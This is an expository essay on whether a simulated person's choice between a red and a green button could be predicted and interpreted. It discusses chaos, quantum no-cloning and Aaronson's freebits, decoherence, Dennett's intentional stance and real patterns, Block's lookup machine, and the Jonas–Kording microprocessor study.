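Bodies also correct disturbances. Suppose something jogs Ada's arm and pushes her finger four centimetres off course. If her eyes and muscles halve the deviation every tenth of a second, the finger is only a little over a millimetre off after half a second. The finger's deviation can shrink exponentially while the molecular errors in the same arm grow exponentially.

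Nerve cells can erase small differences or magnify them. According to Tegmark, a cell fires when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough to open channels. Sodium ions then rush in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. About a million ions cross the membrane in a typical long fibre. A few ions out of place make no difference if the voltage is well below the threshold, or well above it, where the cell fires fully anyway. Close to the threshold, however, they could determine whether the chain reaction starts.

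The physicist Henry Stapp argued in 1993 that brains are often in this sensitive condition. As Tegmark summarises him, a brain can settle into a huge number of firing patterns, and simulations of neural networks indicate that the pattern it reaches can depend on a few synapses, which depend on the positions of a small number of calcium atoms. Stapp may be right about some choices, but probably not all. If Ada has always liked green and the red button is sticky, moving a few calcium atoms is unlikely to make her press red.

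### Forecasting with many runs

Since nobody can find Ada's exact starting state, a forecaster can run the simulation from many slightly different starting states, all compatible with the scan. Weather forecasters do the same and call the collection of runs an ensemble.

Suppose 930 of 1,000 runs end in green. The forecast is then a 93 per cent chance of green. The sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of runs, is

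√(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008,

or about 0.8 percentage points. With 100,000 runs it would fall to about 0.08 points.

The sampling error doesn't measure mistakes that all the runs share. If the builders gave the simulated lamp the wrong colour, so that the green button looked brighter than it really is, every run would contain that mistake, and a million runs would give a very precise but wrong percentage. If the forecaster varies the positions of the molecules but always uses the same guess for Ada's blood sugar, the runs will probably agree with each other too often.

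In a deterministic simulation, the 93 per cent reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about Ada's starting state. Each of the 1,000 starting states leads to one colour, and Ada is in only one state. If her state is like the 70 that led to red, she will press red.

Now suppose Ada has no preference and only 510 of the 1,000 runs end in green. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the runs don't establish which colour the model produces more often. More runs could show which, but if the true share is 51 per cent, someone who bets on green will still lose about 49 times in 100.

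A better scan would help only if the green runs and red runs differ at the start in something a scanner can detect, such as which button Ada is looking at, and not just in the positions of a few atoms. The forecaster could also wait until Ada's arm is moving. Nearly all the runs would probably give the same result by then, but there would be little time left to use the forecast.

### Aaronson's argument

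Nothing so far rules out a scanner much better than any that exists. In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics could prevent anyone from learning enough about a person to predict what they will do. He explores the idea at length but says he remains sceptical of it.

He starts from a prediction game. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, an account of a talk he gave in 2011, describes it as a variation on the Turing test. Someone questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain, and tries to work out which is the human. The model succeeds if it can reproduce the person's answers. In Ada's case, each question would be a choice between the buttons, and the computer would have to give its answer before she moved.

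To build the model, someone has to scan Ada's brain, and here Aaronson brings in the no-cloning theorem, which states that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states of a qubit, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to 0 and 1 separately determines what it does to any combination of them. Given the combination (0 + 1)/√2, the machine must produce

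(00 + 11)/√2.

But two separate copies of the original would be

(00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2.

These are different states, so the machine has failed to copy the combination.

Measuring the state first doesn't get around the no-cloning theorem. *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain* (Gidney, 2016) gives the example of a photon, which can be polarised at any angle. A polariser can only give one of two results, aligned with it or against it, and it forces the photon into the condition it reports.

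The theorem alone doesn't stop a forecaster from giving good odds. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, for example, but they can calculate the probability that it decays within the next minute. Aaronson therefore needs Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which nobody can express even as a probability. He calls quantum states that are uncertain in this way "freebits". They might date from the beginning of the universe and reach us in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from its early history. He told Scientific American that each decision would draw on "fresh" details of the universe's initial state, which nobody had measured or recorded.

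For freebits to make Ada unpredictable, several things would have to be true of her brain and its surroundings:

- Freebits reach her brain without anything having recorded their states on the way.
- Some process in her brain magnifies their effects until they change which nerve cells fire, and does so before she presses.
- No scanner can obtain the details that matter without disturbing them.
- Their effects on her choices have no stable frequencies that a forecaster could learn.

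Magnification is the most plausible of these. One reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that a single photon can have an effect when it hits the retina, which suggests that small causes can have large effects quickly enough. The reader also wondered how a freebit would then differ from ordinary sensory input.

Another reader, Andrew Foland, challenged the idea that freebits could survive from the early universe. The microwave background comes from a hot, thoroughly mixed plasma, which he thought would keep any earlier quantum details from reaching us. Aaronson said this question had worried him a great deal. He replied that a thermal system can contain more information than it seems to, as physicists now suspect of the radiation from black holes, but he accepted that closer study of the plasma might rule out the microwave background as a carrier of freebits. He was also wary of using undiscovered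 particles as carriers, because physicists should already have detected any that interact with ordinary matter often enough to affect brains.

A third reader asked how anyone could tell a photon carrying a freebit from an ordinary one if both produced the same laboratory results. This seems a serious difficulty for the view that freebits would defeat a forecaster. The forecaster could treat freebits as coin tosses and adjust the odds as she observed Ada's presses. This would fail only if the freebits followed no stable pattern.

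Aaronson also discusses the "gerbil objection", in which a computer program gets its random numbers from a gerbil. He is willing to call the gerbil unpredictable in the Knightian sense. That may be awkward for someone who wants to base free will on unpredictability, but it doesn't make the gerbil, or Ada, any easier to predict.

### Learning a quantum state by waiting

Gidney disputes a popular claim that nobody could duplicate a person whose identity depends on quantum information. He argues that a quantum detail which never affects anything Ada does can't matter much to who she is. If it does affect what she does, it leaves evidence each time it does so, and a patient observer might use that evidence to work out the quantum state and then make copies.

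*Eve's Quantum Clone Computer* (2016) spells out the argument. Alice stores secret qubits on a quantum computer that belongs to Eve. Eve carries out every operation Alice requests and sees the result of every measurement. If Alice has one qubit, her first measurement forces it into 0 or 1. Eve sees which, and can prepare as many qubits in that state as she likes. This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem, because Eve has copied the state after the measurement and still doesn't know the original one.

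Alice could try to hide her secret with noise. She links a second qubit to the secret one, rotates the second qubit to blur the connection, measures it, resets it and repeats. Each result still shifts the odds that the secret qubit is 1, up or down by a fixed factor. With the 75-degree rotation in Gidney's example, that factor is about 1.7, so ten more results in one direction than in the other change the odds about 200-fold. The measurements also tend to push the secret qubit further towards whichever state is already more likely. It almost always ends up very close to 0 or 1, and by then Eve knows which.

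A quantum detail that tilted Ada towards green would similarly show up over repeated presses. But the method requires someone to move the quantum information in her brain into a quantum computer, and it yields a later state than the one she started with, so it wouldn't help predict her first press. The storage it needs also becomes impossibly large. Gidney estimates that tracking just forty qubits on an ordinary computer would take yottabytes, each of which is a trillion terabytes.

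Gidney points out that the method never finishes if new entanglement with the outside world keeps forming. Aaronson's proposal similarly has fresh freebits contributing to each decision. Waiting would reveal the freebits Ada had already used, but not the ones that will affect her next press. So Gidney has a good reply to someone who thinks Ada's brain contains a fixed, unknown quantum state, but a weaker reply to Aaronson.

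### How long quantum states last in a brain

Quantum states are also fragile. When a system interacts with its surroundings, combinations such as (0 + 1)/√2 quickly become indistinguishable in practice from ordinary uncertainty between 0 and 1. Physicists call this decoherence, and Tegmark calculated how long it takes in the brain.

Tegmark considered a nerve cell in a quantum superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then each be in a superposition of two positions, inside and outside the cell's membrane, some ten nanometres apart. A single ion's collision with a water molecule would be enough to destroy the superposition, and with a million ions the first collision comes almost at once. Tegmark estimated that the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a nerve cell takes around a thousandth of a second to fire. Even if only one ion were involved,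 the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

Tegmark also estimated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed that the brain performs quantum computation. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, a reply to Tegmark, disputes his assumptions and argues that the corrected times are long enough for the processes Penrose had in mind. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review written from a sceptical physicist's point of view, agrees with Tegmark and finds the times too short by many orders of magnitude. Even if the times are long enough, a quantum computation in microtubules would have to influence Ada's nerve cells to affect her press, and Tegmark argues that this interaction would itself cause decoherence.

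His result is strong evidence against the idea that Ada's brain is a quantum computer, but weaker evidence against Aaronson's argument, which doesn't require a combination to last while she thinks. A freebit only has to affect whether a nerve cell fires, and decoherence doesn't prevent that.

### Whether prediction needs a perfect copy

A forecaster may not need to copy Ada's quantum state. Friends predict each other's choices fairly well without scanning anything, and a gambler who is right 93 per cent of the time doesn't need to be right every time. According to Scientific American, the no-cloning theorem matters only as far as quantum effects matter in the brain. If the mind is mostly classical, the magazine says, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions.

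Suppose freebits settle one press in fifty, because the other influences on Ada are evenly balanced in those cases. If the forecaster can only guess these presses, she will get about half of them wrong, or about one press in a hundred overall. Aaronson's argument, if it succeeded, would rule out a machine that is always right, and perhaps one that always gives the right odds. It would rule out a useful machine only if freebits settled a large share of Ada's choices, and nobody has shown that they settle any.

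### Getting ahead of Ada

Even with a perfect starting state, the computer has to finish before Ada does. Programs that simulate molecules advance in very short steps. The simulations that produced *FlashMD*'s training data used steps of a quarter or half a femtosecond. At half a femtosecond per step, simulating ten seconds takes 2 × 10¹⁶ steps. Adding processors doesn't reduce that number, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Even if a computer could complete a million steps a second regardless of how many molecules it tracked, it would need more than 600 years.

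*FlashMD* trains a neural network on ordinary simulations to predict the positions and momenta of atoms many steps ahead. These longer steps can introduce errors that short steps avoid. For example, networks that predicted positions and momenta about equally well differed greatly in how well they conserved energy. The program can correct the energy after each long step by slightly speeding up or slowing down all the atoms. This method may give good averages for a liquid, but it can't follow individual molecules for long, because its small errors grow like any others.

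Stephen Wolfram argued in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* that some systems, which he called computationally irreducible, allow no real shortcut for predicting their behaviour. By contrast, a formula can give the position of a lone planet orbiting a star in a thousand years without working through the days in between. Wolfram's best-known example of a system without such a shortcut is a row of black and white cells that follows Rule 30. At each step, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black, or if it or its right neighbour is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram believed, but did not prove, that the only general way to find a distant row was to work through roughly as many steps as the rule itself takes.

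If Ada were irreducible in this sense, a forecaster could still predict her with a computer that performed the steps faster than she did, because irreducibility only limits how many steps can be skipped. This would help little with the particle-level simulation, since no computer could come close to simulating Ada's molecules as fast as they move.

However, the forecaster is only asking about a colour, and some questions about a system can be easy even when its detailed behaviour is irreducible. Suppose counters change places on a board by a rule so complicated that the only way to find where one will be after a million moves is to make every move. If no move adds or removes a counter, the number of counters at the end will be the same as at the start. Similarly, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the final position of every molecule in Ada's hand, there may be one for predicting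 "red or green".

Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. Gidney notes that no general method can determine whether a program of Alice's will ever use a particular qubit. Ada could make her choice depend on a calculation, for example by pressing green if 8,051 is prime and red if it isn't. A forecaster who knew her plan wouldn't need to simulate her molecules, but would have to work out whether 8,051 is prime. It equals 83 × 97, so the forecast is red, provided Ada does the calculation correctly.

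## From particle positions to what the agent does

The simulation of Ada produces a list of particle coordinates, with no label for which button she pressed. The readout problem is to specify which of the countless possible lists count as Ada pressing the green button.

### Turning coordinates into actions

The problem is easy for a switch. Suppose the green button pushes one strip of copper against another and completes a circuit. The program then only has to check a few cubic millimetres of the room, and its readout is "green" if the strips are touching at the end of the run.

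The test shows only that something pushed the button, so a falling picture frame would pass it too. The programmers could require Ada's fingertip to be against the button. That would rule out the picture frame, but not a stumble in which she puts out a hand to catch herself. To rule out the stumble, they would have to look at how the movement began.

Other actions are much harder to read from coordinates. Ada could promise to press green tomorrow by saying so, by nodding when someone asks, or by signing a form, and these have hardly any movements in common. An actress who says "I promise" on stage makes the same movements as someone who means it, but promises nothing. A woman who refuses to press, one who can't decide and one who didn't hear the instruction might all stand still in front of the wall for ten seconds.

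The philosopher Ned Block uses throwing to show how much ordinary descriptions of behaviour assume about the mind. He points out that the motions of a throw might be a dance to get rid of ants if they had a different mental cause. A readout for throwing therefore has to examine more than the arm.

The readout for the switch depends only on the final state, x_T. The readout for a refusal depends on the whole sequence from the starting state, x₀, to x_T, and probably on earlier events too, because a refusal responds to a request, which may have been made before x₀. It also depends on local customs, such as what a nod means where Ada lives.

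### Three ways to predict Ada

People routinely classify actions like these without knowing anything about particles. To explain how, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. The particle-level simulation does this on a huge scale, and a cook does it too when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. That prediction would fail if somebody filled the clock with liquid helium, and predicting what the clock would do then would require the physical stance.

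Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants in light of those beliefs.

Suppose Ada has been in the room for an hour, wants to go home, and has read a notice saying that the green button unlocks the door. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit an agent with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Ada therefore knows which button unlocks the door, but probably not how many screws hold up the notice. His rule for desires is to begin with basic ones, such as comfort and the avoidance of pain. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, for instance that a prankster changed the notice. Ada's case involves no such complication, so we predict that she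 will press the green button.

The strategy is imprecise. In a chess game, it might narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen serious candidates. It can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, though it may give good reason to think he won't buy shares in utilities today. If Ada has no reason to prefer either button, it predicts only that she will press one.

Dennett nevertheless claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and in enough variety, really does have beliefs. This seems to include far too much. For example, one could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

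### The Martian physicists

Dennett credits Robert Nozick with the most important objection. In it, Martians are so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour particle by particle. They can forecast, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They are in the position of someone with a perfect simulation of Ada and everyone else. They no more need to think about human beliefs than an engineer needs to think about a thermostat's beliefs. People then seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are too limited to do the physics.

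Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real, objective pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, even by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compares them to someone who studies an engine without realising that a different make of spark plug would work in the same socket. Similarly, Ada could press the green button with her thumb or her elbow, and the door would still open.

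He then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. From her side of the conversation, they learn that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he can't see how the Earthling knew that the man who got out at the wine shop would get back into the car.

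Dennett admits a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against an Earthling already treats him as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, so the Martian can hardly lack the idea of an agent. Dennett suggests disguising the Earthling as a Martian. This fixes the story, but it also shows that the Martians have the concepts they need and merely fail to apply them to people.

A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford also objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations, so the Earthling's forecast would not surprise him. Dennett accepted this, but said that the Martian would still be baffled that the forecast was true. The Martian would have calculated the words one by one, as if from a Ouija board, without understanding how someone who knew nothing about the traffic could be right about the car.

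### Patterns as short descriptions

The reply to Nozick depends on a difference between real patterns and ones that people merely imagine. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if the data have some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If no shorter description exists, the data are random, in a sense Dennett takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

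A pattern can survive some errors. Suppose a printer gets nine of the 900 dots wrong. Each position takes about ten bits to specify, so the rule plus a list of exceptions is still much shorter than 900 bits. If the printer gets a quarter of the dots wrong, listing the 225 positions this way would take about 2,250 bits, more than the picture itself. A better code could reduce the exceptions to about 730 bits, so the pattern still exists but saves little. If each dot has an even chance of being wrong, no pattern remains.

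Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. These rules are the complete physics of the grid. They involve no chance, and nothing about the grid is hidden.

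In Conway's Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks. No cell ever moves, but people watching soon start talking about gliders that travel, collide and get eaten by other shapes. If one glider crosses an otherwise empty grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for 400 ticks, a complete record takes 400 million bits. Someone who knows about gliders needs only its starting position and direction to predict that it will end up 100 squares away along the diagonal. The prediction is a little risky, because stray cells could break the glider up.

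Much larger patterns are possible, including a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone, whom Dennett cites, estimates that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would occupy about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. The computer could play chess against itself, and an observer who understood this could predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells.

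To do so, the observer would need what Dennett calls an "interpretation scheme", which matches arrangements of cells to the moves they stand for. Knowing the physics perfectly is not enough to know that a particular stream of gliders means "rook takes queen". So the readout problem arises even in a world with a few simple rules and no hidden parts.

### Measuring the pattern in Ada's choices

The measure works better on a series of choices than on a single press, because the answer "green" takes only one bit. Suppose Ada visits the room 1,000 times. Each time, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which button will unlock the door and tells her the result. Her presses look as random as the coin tosses, and the table of how often she chose each colour predicts only about half of them.

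But suppose she nearly always presses the button that unlocks the door. Anyone with a record of the coin tosses can then describe her 1,000 choices with one rule and a list of exceptions. If there are 20 exceptions, at about ten bits each, the list takes about 200 bits instead of 1,000. The particle-level simulation could produce the same sequence of colours, but it would need a complete starting state for each visit, and even one starting state is vastly longer than the rule and its exceptions.

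This comparison makes the short description look better than it should, for two reasons. First, the description gives only the colours, while the simulation also gives everything else that happens in the room. Second, the description is short partly because its readers already know how people who want to leave a room tend to behave. Dennett raises a similar problem about giving each picture of dots a name. The message "F" is very short, but it relies on a system with names for every possible picture, and that system has to be counted too. A general understanding of people must also be counted, but it applies to everyone on every occasion, so using it for Ada adds little to the total.

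### What the Martians would be missing

A Martian can apparently find out anything about what would have happened by running the physics again. For example, he can have the broker dial with his thumb and see whether the market reacts in the same way. So it isn't obvious what he still lacks.

The Martian lacks a shortcut, but that may not matter to him, because someone who can do all the physics instantly doesn't need one. If economy were the only benefit of the intentional stance, Nozick's objection would be largely right, because beliefs would only be an aid for people who calculate slowly. The physics is also very economical, since a starting state and a few laws replace the record of every later moment. By the measure in *Real Patterns*, the Martian has already found one excellent pattern.

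The Martian may also be unable to explain Ada's press. A particle history includes everything that led up to it, but doesn't separate what mattered from what didn't. Dennett's example is a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. How well the sign draws a crowd depends on whether passers-by can read it, so it works better in New York than in Tokyo, while the colour of the lettering matters less. The Martian could discover this by rerunning the scene with thousands of different signs, but he would have to sort them by meaning before he could see why some worked and others didn't.

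The same need for sorting limits the questions he can ask. He can ask "What if the red button had been nearer?" just by moving some particles. But to ask "What if Ada had believed that the green button was broken?", he has to know which arrangements of her brain to choose, because countless arrangements would count as having that belief and many others would not. The physics lets him answer any question put in terms of particles, but he can't set up a question about Ada's beliefs until he has solved the readout problem for them. This is probably the best argument that he is missing more than a shortcut.

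It doesn't follow that physics leaves out a fact. Whether a thousand variations on the broker's call would all have the same effect on the market depends only on the starting states and the laws, so a Martian who thought of grouping the results could discover the pattern himself. Dennett goes further and says the pattern is describable "only from that stance". The Martian could start listing every set of movements that would place the order, but the list would go on indefinitely, and by the 1991 measure a description no shorter than the data doesn't capture a pattern. So Dennett's claim is reasonable if "describable" means describable briefly.

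### Whether the patterns depend on the observer

Some philosophers think that Dennett's patterns still depend too much on the observer. Dennett describes Richard Rorty as holding that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. On this view, people who explain each other by beliefs and desires may feel successful only because they all play the same game and encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrology also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, whereas predictions based on beliefs and desires do win bets.

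As Dennett describes his view, Jerry Fodor thought that successful prediction was not enough for beliefs to be real. The pattern in behaviour also had to come from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Dennett thinks the brain may work roughly like that, but he denies that the pattern in behaviour depends on it. To show why, he scatters black dots around five centres, forming five fuzzy bands. A program then repeatedly picks a small group of neighbouring dots and gives them all the colour of the majority. Sharp black bars gradually appear, although no rule in the program specifies bars. Likewise, Ada's behaviour could fit "she wants to go home" very neatly without her brain containing a sentence that expresses that desire.

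His general reply to the charge of subjectivity is that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. This reply handles the lectern and astrology, but it is less successful with a case he raises himself. Two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she will do, but sometimes make opposite predictions, even about matters of life and death. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither can find anything in the results that would help him improve his interpretation.

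Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this understates the disagreement, because switching interpretations, unlike switching temperature scales, can make someone lose a bet. He accepts that there may be no deeper fact that settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs, and that the choice between them would be "up to the observer". His critics are therefore right that his view leaves some questions about belief without an answer. But it doesn't follow that all interpretations are equally good, because people who bet using most of them would lose money.

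A particle-level simulation would settle some of these disputes. If Brown bet that Ada would press green and Jones bet on red, running it could show in advance who would win. It wouldn't show which of them had described her beliefs correctly, since the loser could treat the result as one of the errors he had allowed for.

### The rules and the agent

A reader of the simulation also has to keep track of whether a description applies to the program's rules or to the state that those rules update at each step. Ada is part of the state. If anything in the computer can be said to favour green, it is the simulated Ada, not the rules, which would work just as well for a woman who preferred red or for an empty room. Similarly, in the Game of Life, "travels diagonally" describes a glider, not the rules that update the grid.

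If the simulated Ada misreads the notice and presses red, the simulation may still be accurate, because the real Ada may be about to make the same mistake. But if the simulated Ada presses red because a programmer mistyped an equation, the mistake is in the simulation's rules.

A similar distinction exists between a language model, which resembles the physics, and the characters it writes, which resemble people in the simulated room. The model takes some text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same model can continue a dialogue in the voice of a careful doctor or a quack, so one bad answer from the quack doesn't show that the model can't produce the right one.

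The comparison with Ada is loose. The numbers a language model acquires in training store a great deal of medical knowledge, while the laws of physics contain none. A few pages of dialogue also contain far less information about a doctor than a list of particles contains about Ada. The comparison concerns only the text the model produces, so it gives no reason to think that the calculations behind each word resemble a doctor's thoughts.

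### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

Even if two systems behave identically, different kinds of process may produce their behaviour. The best-known example is a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Suppose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and store in a machine the ones in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might decide what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to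 anything the judge types.

He extends the idea to a robot with a body. If an agent's senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, it could have only a finite number of experiences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. A table for Ada would list her movements in response to every sequence of sights, sounds and touches that could reach her in ten seconds. It would include an entry for a wasp on the green button, which the table of last month's presses lacks.

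Nobody could build it. If Ada's senses could deliver only ten different signals every tenth of a second, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. For an hour's typed conversation, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any input.

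The machine is a problem for Dennett's claim that anything whose behavior can be predicted well enough from the intentional stance has beliefs, since the machine's behavior could be predicted very well that way. According to Block, Dennett responded to an earlier version of the paper in 1978 by suggesting an added condition, that an intelligent system must give its sensible responses without needing resources that grow explosively as the task gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

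Block also describes a machine that avoids the explosion. It calculates the path of every elementary particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot that behaves just as the person would. Running it for a year instead of an hour means solving the same equations more times, not storing a vastly larger table. Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, but he says he has given only part of an argument for that and warns that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. William Lycan, for example, pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing in a person's brain might find it absurd that the bouncing molecules had anything to do with experience.

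A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's case is unsound because the look-up machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, makes it unintelligent. If so, the machine doesn't show that intelligence depends on internal processes. But the table for Ada would still differ from the particle-level simulation of her because, like the table of her past presses, it has no parts that correspond to hers.

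Someone who wants to know which button Ada will press could use either the simulation or the table. The two differ on questions that the table's makers didn't anticipate. Suppose a doctor wants to know how Ada would choose after being injected with a sedative. He could add the drug's molecules to her blood in the simulation and run the program again. The table has no entry for a change in her blood, because it lists responses only to what she sees, hears and feels.

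## Reading the simulated agent's beliefs, aims and other internal states

The doctor who gives the simulated Ada a sedative may want to know why she presses a button, as well as which one. Ada might press red because she no longer believes the notice about the door, or because she no longer cares about going home. The simulation contains the details of her brain that its builders chose to include, so it should contain the answer, but the doctor still has to find it.

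### What complete access allows

Living brains are hard to observe. Electrodes reach few cells and can damage tissue, and brain scanners blur together the activity of many thousands of cells. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) notes that most recordings cover only hundreds of cells for tens of minutes.

Someone studying a simulated brain can copy any number from the computer's memory without affecting the run. This works even for a quantum simulation, as long as an ordinary computer stores the numbers that describe each quantum state. (On a quantum computer, measuring the simulated particles would disturb them, just as measuring real ones does.)

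The researcher can also return to a saved state, change one thing and resume the run. Suppose the simulated Ada presses green after 4.1 seconds. The researcher goes back to the third second, silences a small group of neurons and resumes the run. If Ada now presses red, the activity of those neurons may have led her to press green in the first run. Because tiny changes grow, the researcher should repeat the comparison from many slightly different starting states before drawing a firm conclusion.

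However, the readout problem remains, because the computer's memory lists particles or neurons and has no entry for "believes that the green button unlocks the door". Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that better laboratory tools might eventually make interpreting data a bigger obstacle for neuroscience than obtaining it. A complete simulation of Ada would supply all the data, leaving only the problem of interpreting it.

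An online essay, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge adds the agent's internal mechanisms, and structured white-box knowledge adds what those mechanisms do or mean, for example that one of them holds beliefs. A particle-level simulation of Ada provides black-box and white-box knowledge, but not structured white-box knowledge.

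### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

Jonas and Kording tested how much a neuroscientist could learn from complete access to a system. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) were connected, and written a program that simulated every one of them. The simulated chip could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

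Jonas and Kording could check the results because engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers in small stores called registers. The circuits that add numbers are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of the methods would lead towards this description.

| Method | What it returned | Why it fell short |
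|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as transistors that store a value | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups don't explain how it computes |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needs, and 186 that only one game needs | Each transistor does a small, general job, such as part of an addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The examples they examined weren't directly related to brightness |
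| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones overall, as in brains | The pattern doesn't reveal the simple interactions behind it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It also missed some obvious ones |
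| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Finding these signals says little about how the chip processes information |

The experiment with disabled transistors would probably mislead people most easily. No transistor specialises in *Donkey Kong*, even if disabling one stops that game from starting but not the other two. Similarly, silencing some of Ada's neurons might stop her pressing green because those neurons help her see colours, stretch out her arm or stay awake.

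The chip simulation reproduced the games accurately throughout, so Jonas and Kording had excellent predictions and as much data as they wanted. They concluded that the methods had found interesting structure but fell far short of an engineer's understanding of the chip.

### Objections to the comparison

Neurons are noisier than transistors, have far more inputs, work in parallel on a much larger scale, and evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be cautious about generalising between processors and brains, but they argue that several of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and made of only one kind of part.

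Another objection is that the chip is a general-purpose computer. *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* because of the program stored in the game cartridge, so the processor's wiring was a poor place to look for the difference. A brain stores much of what it has learned in its connections, so looking for the neurons that Ada uses to recognise green may be more sensible than looking for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. This objection weakens the result about disabled transistors, but it doesn't explain why the other methods also did badly.

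The experiments were also crude. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started them up. Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more by making the chip repeat one operation, such as the same addition, and that someone who knew to look for an adding circuit could have searched for one. Researchers with a simulated Ada could design tasks like this. Jonas and Kording's result is therefore strong evidence that complete access isn't enough for understanding, but much weaker evidence that understanding can't be achieved.

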